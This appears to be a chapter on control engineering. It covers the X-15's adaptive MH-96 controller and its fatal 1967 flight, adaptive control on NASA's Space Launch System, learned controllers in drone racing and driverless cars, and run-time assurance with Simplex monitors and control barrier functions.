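### The MH-96 on the X-15

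Engineers flew an adaptive controller long before they had this theory. NASA and the US Air Force operated the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, from 1959 to 1968. It climbed from dense air to altitudes where the air was too thin for its control surfaces to have much effect, then re-entered within minutes. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Honeywell. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers its 65 flights.

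The MH-96 raised its gain until the control loop was close to instability and had begun to oscillate slightly. It then measured the oscillation and adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. This small oscillation served as a permanent test signal. Unlike the simple law above, the MH-96 could lower its gain as well as raise it.

This method depended on telling that oscillation apart from everything else in the signal. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements all contain some of the same frequencies, so these sources often drove the gain down unnecessarily. A large, slow signal could instead saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, causing the gain to rise past the stable limit. NASA reports two flights on which saturation left the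 aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

The system also had advantages. Its engineers could design it without accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. They once coated one of the two horizontal tail surfaces with half an inch of experimental material, and the handling did not change. During re-entry, the MH-96 damped out oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s. In a simulator, it kept the handling acceptable after engineers had altered the aerodynamics enough to make the aircraft unflyable without assistance. But they compared it only with no assistance, so the test does not separate the benefit of adaptation from that of feedback.

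In denser air, pilots rated the fixed-gain aircraft about as highly as the adaptive one. Thompson and Welsh noted that the fixed-gain aircraft handled satisfactorily up to speeds above Mach 6, and they doubted that aircraft with less extreme missions needed adaptive control.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct to the second Major Michael Adams's flight in the X-15-3, which was planned to reach 250,000 feet. A pod on the right wing tip held a motor-driven probe that had flown before only at lower altitudes. A B-52 released the aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor began to arc, sending electrical noise through the aircraft for nearly three minutes.

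The noise repeatedly pushed the MH-96's gain down. At lower altitudes this would have mattered little, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. Above the atmosphere, though, the pilot steered with small rockets, which the MH-96 was designed to switch on when its average gain reached 90% and off when it fell to 60%. The rockets were therefore off for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit indicated this. By chance, they had just come back on each time Adams began a planned manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded as he expected.

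Adams reported computer and instrument warning lights at 10:31:28. Six seconds later, as the day's experiments required, he switched his main attitude indicator to a mode for precise pointing, which changed the information it displayed. While rocking the wings for another experiment, he banked more than planned, and the nose began to drift to the right. Ground controllers had evidence of malfunctions but kept telling him that he looked good.

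At 10:33:05 the pilot took direct control of the rockets with a second stick at his left hand. He apparently read the indicator as if it were in its normal mode, and he turned the nose further from the flight path. By the time the aircraft had descended through 240,000 feet, it was flying sideways, and it entered a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down in a 45-degree dive. During the spin, large commands and rapid rotation had hidden the oscillation that the MH-96 measured, so it had raised its gains to their maximum. The gains now needed to be much lower because the air was denser, but the pitch gain stayed high. At 10:34:37 the loop became unstable, and the horizontal tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees as fast as their actuators could move them. Those surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so Adams lost control of both. The aircraft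 began to break up 17 seconds later, and he died.

### Whether adaptation was to blame

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing started the accident and that the oscillations the MH-96 induced broke the aircraft apart. They think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to the left-hand stick, and doing so would probably have prevented the final oscillations. He could also have reduced the gain by hand, but he had no indication that it was too high, and violent motion was throwing him about.

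Thompson and Welsh agree that the accident had several causes. Faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final loss of control. They still hold that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", because it was meant to work despite such practical limitations.

*Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) had described a similar oscillation, mostly in roll, with the X-15's earlier, non-adaptive stability system. But engineers can test a fixed gain at a given flight condition to find out whether it causes oscillation there. The MH-96 reached a high gain during the spin and kept it as the aircraft descended into denser air, where that gain was dangerous.

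*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few such vehicles have carried crews, so we can infer little from this about how often to expect another.

Forty years after the crash, a team from MIT and Boeing tested whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, representing the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spinning dive, much as the real one had.

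They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that starts from a schedule of stored gains and adds an adaptive correction. It also calculates how much of the error comes from actuators at their limits and excludes that part from the adaptation, which addresses a weakness that had made the MH-96 dangerous. In the simulation, the new controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

Dydek and colleagues conclude that, with modern control, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe. Their simulation is too different from the accident to support this. In the accident, noise lowered a gain and switched off the rockets, and the pilot then misread his display. The simulation replaced the noise with a damaged tail surface and the pilot with a standard PID controller. It does suggest that later theory can handle a fault that defeats the MH-96.

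### Later tests and the Space Launch System

NASA tried adaptation on a modified F-15 in the 2000s, using a neural network that continued to adjust in flight. The engineers simulated a jam in one half of the horizontal tail and had pilots fly in formation with the adaptation on and off. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the response in pitch, but that pilots tended to set off oscillations in roll as they corrected the aircraft. The engineers had chosen the jam and prepared for it, so the mixed result is a reason for caution about how adaptation would handle unexpected failures.

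Adaptation has a smaller role in the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket. A conventional controller steers the rocket, and an adaptive component turns the controller's overall response up or down. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Control of NASA's Space Launch System* (2019), the component increases the response when the rocket strays too far from its commanded attitude. It reduces the response when the controller's command contains unwanted oscillations, which can come from the flexible structure, the sloshing propellant or the actuators.

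*Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* reports that the conventional controller met its stability criteria without the adaptive component. That component is for conditions worse than those the engineers designed for, and they limited its authority. Such a limit helps preserve stability. In the earlier example, limiting an adaptive multiplier to between one half and two would keep a gain of 5 between 2.5 and 10. Every gain in that range would be stable for the plant with a = 1, although engineers would still have to check rapid changes between gains.

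Two of the designers, Orr and VanZwieten, say they wanted something this simple because many adaptive systems are mathematically rigorous but still look like a "black box" to a cautious systems engineer. Their component keeps a direct connection to the gain margins that engineers use for fixed controllers.

NASA justifies the addition partly with a review of launch vehicle failures from 1990 to 2002. The review found that advanced guidance, navigation and control might have mitigated more than 40% of the failures caused by malfunctions in other vehicle systems. Advanced guidance, navigation and control includes much more than adaptive control, so the figure doesn't show how many rockets adaptation alone would have saved.

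According to *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*, the adaptive component was the only part of the rocket's autopilot that had not flown before 2013. That year NASA ran the rocket's software on an F/A-18 fighter modified to respond in pitch like the much slower rocket. The aircraft flew more than 100 simulated ascents, some under extreme conditions. In some tests the engineers amplified a vibration of the airframe until the control loop became unstable, and the adaptive component suppressed the vibration.

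The component flew on the rocket during the Artemis I launch of 16 November 2022, which VanZwieten, Orr and colleagues describe as a groundbreaking demonstration. One successful launch shows that the component can fly without doing harm. The F/A-18 flights are better evidence that it can correct serious problems with a controller, because engineers deliberately created such problems in those flights.

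### Civil certification

Civil regulators have been slower to accept adaptive control. Konatala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in US airspace. They attribute this partly to undefined specifications, the difficulty of proving stability and a lack of effective monitoring tools. The ability to build such systems is not the obstacle, because operational aircraft had been flying with them since Thompson and Welsh's time.

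Konatala and colleagues have flown a controller that learns in operation on a Cessna Citation II, a research aircraft certified to the European standard for large aeroplanes. The controller keeps re-estimating a simple local model of the aircraft from sensor data and recomputes its control law from that model. The researchers describe the flights as the first such demonstration on this class of aircraft.

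According to their list of 15 requirements, they had assessed whether the controller behaved consistently under similar conditions and whether it could adapt when the crew lowered the flaps or landing gear, an indirect substitute for a failure. They had not yet assessed its behaviour in turbulence, its handling qualities for a pilot or its response to an engine failure.

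## The case for learning before release and then freezing the controller

The fixed and adaptive controllers described so far follow formulas that engineers wrote, even when an update rule changes some of the numbers in them. Advocates of learning a controller and then freezing it point to tasks where nobody can write the formula but examples or a simulator are available.

The case for learning before release is clearest with camera images. A racing drone has to find the next gate in the images from its camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose gate detector receives images of 384 × 384 pixels. A hand-written rule would have to specify how 147,456 pixels reveal a gate at any distance and angle, in any light and through motion blur. People recognise the gate at once but cannot state such a rule. But they can mark the gate in a set of images, and an algorithm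 can then adjust a neural network to mark the same pixels. The team trained its network on seven synthetic images for every real one, with random changes in lighting, colour and perspective.

Walking on rough ground is also difficult, because designers cannot know beforehand whether the ground will be wet, loose or sloping. The laws of physics that govern the contact between foot and ground are known, but the outcome depends on these conditions. The forces also jump whenever a foot lands or slips, so the smooth equations used to calculate a gain margin are of limited use. A simulator can still compute millions of steps on many kinds of ground, and an algorithm can search for a controller that keeps the robot upright in most of them.

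Once the learned controller is frozen, testers examine the same parameters the public will depend on. Those parameters cannot change in flight the way the MH-96's gains did on the X-15.

### Examples and rewards

In imitation learning, developers record what a skilled person sees and does, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its commands match the person's. But a good driver's recordings contain few examples of a car drifting off the road. Suppose a network makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, and each mistake leads to situations its examples do not cover, where it makes a mistake at every later step. Over 100 steps it will make 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered at once. Without recovery, doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. Developers therefore add examples of recovery, sometimes by letting the network drive and having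 an expert supply the correct command for each situation it gets into.

Reinforcement learning needs no examples of correct commands. The designers write a reward, which is a score for how well things are going, and the algorithm searches for a controller that collects as much of it as possible. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, gave a simulated racing drone this reward at each step:

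reward = old distance to the gate − new distance to the gate − 0.01 × rate of rotation

If the drone moves from 5.0 to 4.8 metres from the gate while rotating at 3 radians per second, it scores 0.2 − 0.03 = 0.17 points. A collision subtracts 10 points, and finishing the race adds 10. The algorithm flies the simulated drone many times with small random variations in its commands, then adjusts the weights to make the commands that led to high total scores more likely. It needs only the outcomes of the flights, not the simulator's equations.

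The method requires a great deal of practice. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, trained a drone controller for 200 million steps, which took about half an hour with 4,096 simulated drones running at once. At 50 commands a second, a single real drone would have had to fly for 46 days, crashing often early on.

El Mabsout points out that writing the reward is hard enough to have become its own research field. He adds that two training runs with the same reward can produce controllers that behave differently, depending on the random numbers each run starts with. A team that retrains a controller therefore has to test the new one, even if nothing else has changed.

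### Randomising the simulator

A simulator never matches the real machine exactly, and a controller that exploits the simulator's errors will fail on the real machine. Developers commonly respond by drawing the mass, drag, motor strength and other properties at random from chosen ranges at the start of each simulated practice flight, so that the controller has to work across those ranges.

With its two actuator lags, the plant x′ = ax + u from the earlier sections is stable for every value of a from 1 to 4 only if the gain is between 4 and 7.2. A search that drew a at random between 1 and 4 would reject other gains, because they would fail in some practice flights. Randomisation can thus find the kind of tolerance that engineers calculate for a fixed gain, even for plants too complicated for the calculation. But it does not prove that the controller will work across the whole range, and it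 cannot find a single rule that does so if none exists.

To train their most reliable network, Bahnam and colleagues varied almost every property of the simulated drone by about 50%. That network succeeded on 38 of 43 real flights. They trained their fastest network with narrower ranges for many properties. They report a clear trade-off between speed and robustness, although the networks were also trained with different rewards. On the fastest lap, the drone finished even though the measured forces at times differed from the nominal model by more than 30%.

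The simulator predicted the drone's lap times in real flights well, but it predicted crash rates poorly because it did not reproduce the errors that the vision system made on the real track.

### Races against human champions

Drone racing has become a standard test of learned control. In 2022 a team from the University of Zurich and Intel raced a drone system called Swift against three human champions. The track had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and the first drone to complete three laps won (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). The champions had a week to practise, and all the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion.

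Swift used one neural network to find the corners of the gates, conventional software to estimate position and speed from those corners, and a second network to choose the commands. The team trained the second network in simulation and then recorded some real flights. They added statistical models of the differences between simulation and real flight to the simulator, and trained the network further.

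Swift won 15 of the 25 races, including most of those against each champion, and its best race time was half a second faster than any person's. Of its ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and only two from being slower. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and it measured its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. However, its camera supplied only a quarter as many images per second as the pilots' cameras.

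The races in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 had stricter rules. Each autonomous drone had one forward-facing camera and motion sensors, the hall had no tracking system, and an outside organisation chose the track and built the drones. The winning entry, from Delft University of Technology, used a neural network with three layers of 64 neurons, which sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

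The Delft drone beat three human champions in a knockout. The official results give it times of 17.18 and 16.59 seconds in the first two heats and list no finishing time for either opponent. They list no time for either side in the final, so speed over the full course did not decide it. Times listed for other heats ranged from 19.14 to 24.07 seconds. The Delft drone was clearly faster when it finished, but three heats are too few to give a reliable estimate of how often it would finish.

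In January 2026 a human pilot, Minchan Kim, beat the drone of TII Racing, a team from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, by five races to four. According to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026), the team had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, but its drone hit a gate in the deciding race and did not recover. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, quotes Aaesha Al Shehhi, one of the team's researchers, as saying that Kim could recover from a crash and the drone could not. She also attributed failures to lighting that was missing from the training and to disturbances from other drones. Kaufmann and colleagues had reported similar weaknesses in Swift, which had not been trained to recover from a crash and could fail if the track looked different.

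### Whether a conventional controller could have done it

A win over a human pilot does not show that the controller had to be learned. Song and colleagues tested whether learning was needed by comparing a learned controller with two conventional ones on the same track. Both conventional controllers used model predictive control, which uses a model of the drone to calculate the best commands for the next short period, carries out only the first, and then recalculates. One tracked a trajectory that specified where the drone should be at every moment, while the other followed a planned path but could set its own timing.

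The designers gave all three the same simple model of the drone. The table shows the success rate and the average lap time.

| Test | Tracking a trajectory | Following a path | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the simple model | 44%, 4.92 s | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Simulation with realistic aerodynamics | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Real drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

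The conventional controllers were slightly faster when the model was nearly right. They were much less reliable when it was wrong.

To find the reason, Song and colleagues first gave reinforcement learning the conventional controller's objective of staying close to the planned trajectory. It tracked less accurately than model predictive control, so learning was not the better optimisation method. They then used the same algorithm to train two networks, one to track the trajectory and one to make progress towards the next gate, without randomising the simulator for either. With realistic aerodynamics, the tracking network failed and the progress network passed every gate.

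They conclude that learning won because it could optimise a better objective. A trajectory includes a timetable. If a weak battery puts the drone behind schedule, a controller that tracks the trajectory may hit the gate while cutting a corner to catch up. The progress reward has no timetable, so the drone can take a different line from wherever it is. Standard optimal control methods cannot use that reward directly because it lacks the smooth mathematical form they require.

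The conventional methods could also fly the real track reliably, but more slowly. Earlier researchers had planned the trajectory for less thrust than the drone could deliver, and completed every flight with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. Others had an expert tune the path-following controller at the track and averaged 5.8 seconds. The learned controller's advantage of about half a second a lap decides a race, but an operator delivering parcels might give it up for a controller that is easier to analyse.

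*Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest approach yet demonstrated for cars and drones at the limit of handling. It is less clear whether learning is also stronger in ordinary flight. Kunapuli and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had favoured learning. Researchers usually trained the network on the task but tuned the conventional controller by hand while the drone hovered, and often gave only the network information about the path ahead.

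The Kunapuli team therefore gave both controllers the same objective, the same practice data and the next ten points on the path. The conventional controller was a fixed formula that calculated the acceleration needed to correct the position, then the tilt and thrust needed to produce that acceleration. It had eight gains to tune. The learned controller and a second network that helped train it had 275,717 parameters in total.

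With equal treatment, most of the difference disappeared. On a plain drone following curved paths, the learned controller averaged a position error of 0.119 metres, compared with 0.158 for the formula. It recovered faster from a bad starting position but settled with a small permanent error, whereas the formula's error fell to zero. On a drone with a fixed arm, the formula scored 13.8 out of 15 overall and the learned controller scored 13.6.

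The learned controller did much better at sudden movements. When the drone had 1.09 seconds to reach and catch a thrown ball, it caught every ball, while the formula caught 37%. With 1.99 seconds the two were almost equal, at 99% and 97%.

A learned network can exploit any detail that its simulator gets wrong, more than a formula with eight gains can. In one experiment, a network trained in a simulation without motor lag and limits scored 2.9 out of 15 when tested with them. The eight-gain formula, tuned in the same simplified simulation, scored 12.7. Training with realistic motors raised the network's score to 13.1, slightly above the formula's 12.6 after the same change.

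These tests were all run in simulation on one kind of aircraft, but they weaken the claim that learning is generally better for control. A designer whose drone moves slowly and must hold its position precisely has little reason to give up the formula. The tests don't affect the argument for learned vision, because both controllers received the drone's exact position and didn't have to work it out from images.

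### What a frozen network can still change

A controller with frozen weights can still behave as if it were retuning itself, provided that it has a memory. Take the earlier plant x′ = x + bu, which no constant gain stabilises for every actuator effectiveness b from 1 to 20. A controller that remembers its latest command u, and measures how fast x is changing, can work out b:

b = (x′ − x)/u

If x is 0.5, u is −0.2 and x changes at −3.5 per second, then b is 20. If x changes at 0.3 per second instead, b is 1. The controller can then apply the gain 5/b, which keeps the product of gain and effectiveness at 5, inside the stable range of 1 to 16.2. It uses a gain of 0.25 for one plant and 5 for the other, although its formula never changes. (With slow actuators, u has to be the actuator's actual position and not the command.)

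Nobody has to write such a formula for a network. If the simulator varies b between practice flights and the network receives its recent measurements and commands, training will favour weights that extract b from those inputs.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) applied this principle to four-legged robots in a method called rapid motor adaptation. They trained a walking controller in simulation and gave it information that a real robot would not have, such as the friction of the ground, the weight of the load and the strength of the motors. A network compressed these properties into a few numbers. They then trained another network to estimate the same numbers from about half a second of the robot's recent movements and commands. They kept both the controller and the estimator frozen on the real robot. When the robot stepped onto sand, its legs responded differently to commands, which changed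 the estimate and therefore the gait. In simulation, this method succeeded more often than a single controller trained under randomised conditions without an estimator.

A frozen controller can cope with a changed plant without an update rule that could let a gain keep rising slowly for hours, which removes part of the case for adapting in operation. If the controller's memory covers only half a second, an error in its estimate can last no more than half a second after the measurements that caused it, although that may be long enough for a fall.

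The estimate is still less reliable when signals are steady, because they carry little information. In the example, an error of 0.1 in measuring x′ changes the estimate of b by 0.5 when u is −0.2, but by 10 when u is −0.01. Nothing ensures that the network will respond sensibly to changes outside its training, either. If the designers varied friction and load but never simulated a broken leg, the estimator will still output some combination of friction and load when a leg breaks.

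Testing also becomes harder when a controller has memory, because the same measurement can lead to different commands. Testers have to check the commands for sequences of measurements instead of single ones, and at 100 measurements a second, a half-second sequence contains 50 sets of readings. After an accident, investigators can still replay the recorded readings, as they can with any fixed controller.

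### Learned driving

Road traffic is the largest trial of learned control so far. Developers of driverless cars arrange the neural networks in a modular design, an end-to-end design or, in many cases, something in between. In a modular design, one component finds other road users, another predicts where they will go, another plans a path, and a controller follows it. In an end-to-end design, developers train a single network to turn sensor readings into a path or into steering and braking commands.

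Engineers can test each module separately and add a written rule, such as a speed limit, to the planner. But every connection between modules discards information. A tracker may report a pedestrian's position but not the turn of her head that suggests she is about to cross. The results of Song and colleagues support this objection, since the planned trajectory passed from planner to controller limited the conventional drones' performance.

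The Delft drone shows both a drawback and a benefit of separating perception from control. Its control network treated the estimated position as exact, even when the camera had provided little information, and Bahnam and colleagues suggest end-to-end training as a remedy. But the separate gate detector helped them in Abu Dhabi when a crash shifted the camera. They recalculated the camera's angle by comparing where the gates should have appeared with where the detector had found them. A single network that turned images directly into motor commands would not have given them detected gate positions to compare.

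Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the longest public record. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or 95% fewer, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. This implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58.

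Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports an 82% reduction in all crashes with injuries. Waymo bases its human benchmark on police reports and local mileage, and applies a 32% correction to injury crashes because some go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters. An early study by Kusano and colleagues found a similar reduction of 80% over 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

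These comparisons come from the company or its employees, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published an independent one in July 2026. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that driverless car companies must report minor contacts that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read 736 reports and kept only the 22% describing crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported. They compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

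The overall figure averages over large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. A crash record from one operating domain is therefore weak evidence about another.

Newer equipment in human-driven cars explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers, although some critics consider it the main cause because the human figures include old cars without automatic emergency braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars with driver assistance.

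Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to show how often they kill people. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and fewer if its streets are safer than average. The crash rates also reflect expensive sensors, detailed maps and a restricted area, so they do not show how much learning contributes, and no company has driven a comparable distance with hand-written rules alone. The rates are still good evidence that a system with learned components can have fewer crashes than people do in the places it was built for.

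### Unfamiliar conditions and retraining

A system can have a low average crash rate and still have a dangerous gap in what it has learned. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must stop when such a bus shows its red lights and extends its stop arm. The school district in Austin had counted about 20 violations since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated the software to correct the problem. Waymo said that nobody was injured, so the violations do not appear in the injury statistics. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a similar concern from Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that published totals can make unusual cases seem less important.

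The rule about school buses is short and well known, but to follow it a car has to recognise the bus, its lights and the stop arm from many angles, and know on which roads oncoming traffic is exempt. The case against learned control is that nobody can list in advance the scenes in which this recognition will fail. Engineers usually know the range of airspeeds for which they designed a gain schedule, and an instrument shows when the aircraft has left that range. No comparable instrument measures how unfamiliar a street scene is. A network still produces an output for an arrangement of lights it was not trained on, often without any sign that the output is less reliable than usual.

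Advocates reply that a fleet encounters these cases and its developer can learn from them. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. A situation that arises once in ten million miles would have occurred about five times in that period. Waymo estimates that a person drives 850,000 miles in a lifetime, so only about one driver in twelve would ever encounter it. The company can add the recordings to its training data, test a new version, and send it to every car, which passes on the experience more completely than any human driver can.

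How well this works depends on how the rare cases are distributed. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each arising once in a billion miles, so that one of them occurs every million miles. In 50 million miles the fleet would encounter about 50 of them, and if retraining fixed every one, the overall rate would fall by only 5%. Retraining achieves much more if each new example also improves how the network handles similar cases. Advocates expect this of large networks, but the incidents in Austin after the first update show that a correction can fail to remove even a known fault.

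Each version of the software is frozen, but retraining still changes the service, and engineers have to decide how much of the evidence from the old version still applies. Every car runs the same software, so a bad update would put the same new fault into all of them. Some developers therefore add a simpler safety layer that does not depend on the network.

Learning from a fleet also works only if the first few failures are tolerable. A taxi that wrongly passes a school bus will usually do no harm, and the company can correct the software before one does. Al Shehhi said of her racing drones that "you only discover the problems after the flight", which is acceptable for a machine weighing about a kilogramme in an enclosed hall. The operators of a Moon rocket or a chemical reactor have no fleet to reveal such problems, and may not get a second attempt.

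## The case for a learned controller supervised by a simple one

Operators who cannot risk learning from failures may still be able to use a learned controller if a simpler mechanism stops its mistakes from causing harm. The interlocks on the Therac-20 protected against software errors in this way. Run-time assurance extends this protection from one forbidden action to the whole motion of a machine. A simple component supervises the main controller while it runs and overrides it when necessary, and engineers concentrate their proofs and tests on the simple component.

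### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed with colleagues in the 1990s. Sha described it in a 2001 article, *Using simplicity to control complexity*. Its original purpose was to let engineers try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

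A Simplex system has three parts. The primary controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. The backup performs less well but is simple enough to verify. A monitor decides which of the two controls the plant.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the monitor works. At each step, it calculates the state the plant would reach under the primary controller's command. If the backup could still recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command instead. If the backup can recover from the plant's starting state, it can also recover from every later state.

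This argument applies to any primary controller, whether it is a neural network, a human pilot or a program sent in by a stranger. At the Robotarium, a laboratory, people run their own code on small robots over the internet. The operators can't check every program beforehand, so a supervisor alters any command that would make the robots collide. Because the safety proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, engineers don't have to repeat it each time a developer retrains a network.

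Hobbs and colleagues would not use run-time assurance everywhere. If a simple controller meets the requirements, or engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively, a supervisor only adds cost and more parts that can fail. On this point they agree with the defenders of simple design.

### The recoverable set

Safety depends on switching to the backup in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but which no controller can save. The recoverable set contains only states from which the backup, if it takes over now, can keep the system within its safety limits from then on, so it excludes states like this one. Its size depends on both the backup and the plant. A backup that can steer and brake can rescue a car from more situations than one that can only brake.

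The backup must also bring the system to a state where it can safely stay, because swerving around one obstacle could put it in the path of another. A car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can coast on an orbit at a safe distance from other craft.

For a simple plant, engineers can work out a formula for the edge of the recoverable set before release. For a complicated one, the onboard computer can simulate the backup controller from the current state many times a second and check where the system would end up. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

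With simulation, the backup also does not have to produce a new recovery plan every time, because the computer can store the last plan that passed the check and follow that instead. Even a neural network could then propose the plans, as long as the check is correct and the plant can follow the plan.

### A braking example

Suppose that a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The backup brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds, during which the speed stays the same. The car then needs

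speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 20 × 0.5 + 400/12 = 43.3 metres

The monitor must start the backup before the gap falls below this distance. At 10 m/s the car needs 13.3 metres, and at 30 m/s it needs 90. These pairs of speed and distance mark the edge of the recoverable set.

If the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, it has to act earlier. Suppose the learned controller commands an acceleration of 3 m/s². By the next check, the car will be 2 metres closer and travelling at 20.3 m/s, and it will need 44.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to reject that command if the gap is less than 46.5 metres.

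As long as these figures are right, the car stops in time even if the learned controller never reacts to the obstacle. But if the road is wet and allows braking at only 3 m/s², the car needs 77 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumes 6 m/s² starts the backup at 43 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at 14 m/s, or about 51 km/h. This happens even though the monitor's program has no error, because its guarantee holds only if its assumptions about the road, the brakes, the delay and the measured gap are correct.

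The designers could assume the worst road from the start. The car would have to keep 77 metres from any obstacle at 20 m/s, or slow to 14.7 m/s wherever it could see only 43 metres ahead. They could also measure the road's grip, but then the guarantee would depend on that measurement. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general method in which engineers add a disturbance to the model, state its maximum size, and require the backup to recover for every value up to that maximum, which somebody still has to justify.

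### Switching and filtering

A Simplex monitor leaves the main controller alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. In the braking example, a passenger would notice nothing until the car was 43 metres from the obstacle, then feel full braking. A filter intervenes earlier and changes the command as little as possible.

Engineers build such filters with a control barrier function, h(x). Here x is the state of the plant, and h is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter allows a command u only if

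∂h/∂x × (f(x) + g(x)u) + c × h(x) ≥ 0

In this inequality, f(x) is the rate at which the state would change without a command, and g(x)u is the rate that the command u adds, so their sum is the total rate of change of the state. Multiplying it by ∂h/∂x, the sensitivity of h to the state, gives the rate at which h changes. The positive constant c sets how quickly the system may approach the edge, because h can fall by no more than c times its current value per second. As h nears zero it can fall only slowly, so it never becomes negative. Of all the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter chooses the one closest to the main controller's command.

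For the braking car, let d be the gap, v the speed and u the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. Without the delay, which would complicate the formula, the barrier function is

h = d − v²/12

The gap shrinks at the rate v, so h changes at the rate −v − vu/6. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ 6ch/v − 6

The table shows the highest acceleration that each method allows at 20 m/s.

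| Gap | Switching | Filter with c = 0.5 per second | Filter with c = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | No limit | 1.0 m/s² | 8.0 m/s² |
| 60 m | No limit | −2.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| 50 m | No limit | −3.5 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | No limit | −5.0 m/s² | −4.0 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² |

If the learned controller brakes at 2 m/s² when the gap is 50 metres, the filter with c = 0.5 increases the braking to 3.5 m/s², while the filter with c = 1 leaves it unchanged. Inside the recoverable set, full braking always satisfies the inequality, so the filter always has a command that the brakes can deliver.

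Hobbs and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation of a vehicle whose primary controller always commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. The filters were slightly more cautious than the switches, but their commands changed smoothly. Filters also need more computing power, because they solve a small optimisation problem at every step. The main difficulty is finding h. For a car and a wall, h can be written in one line, but for a complicated plant, methods that produce a formula often give a recoverable set much smaller than the true one.

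### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

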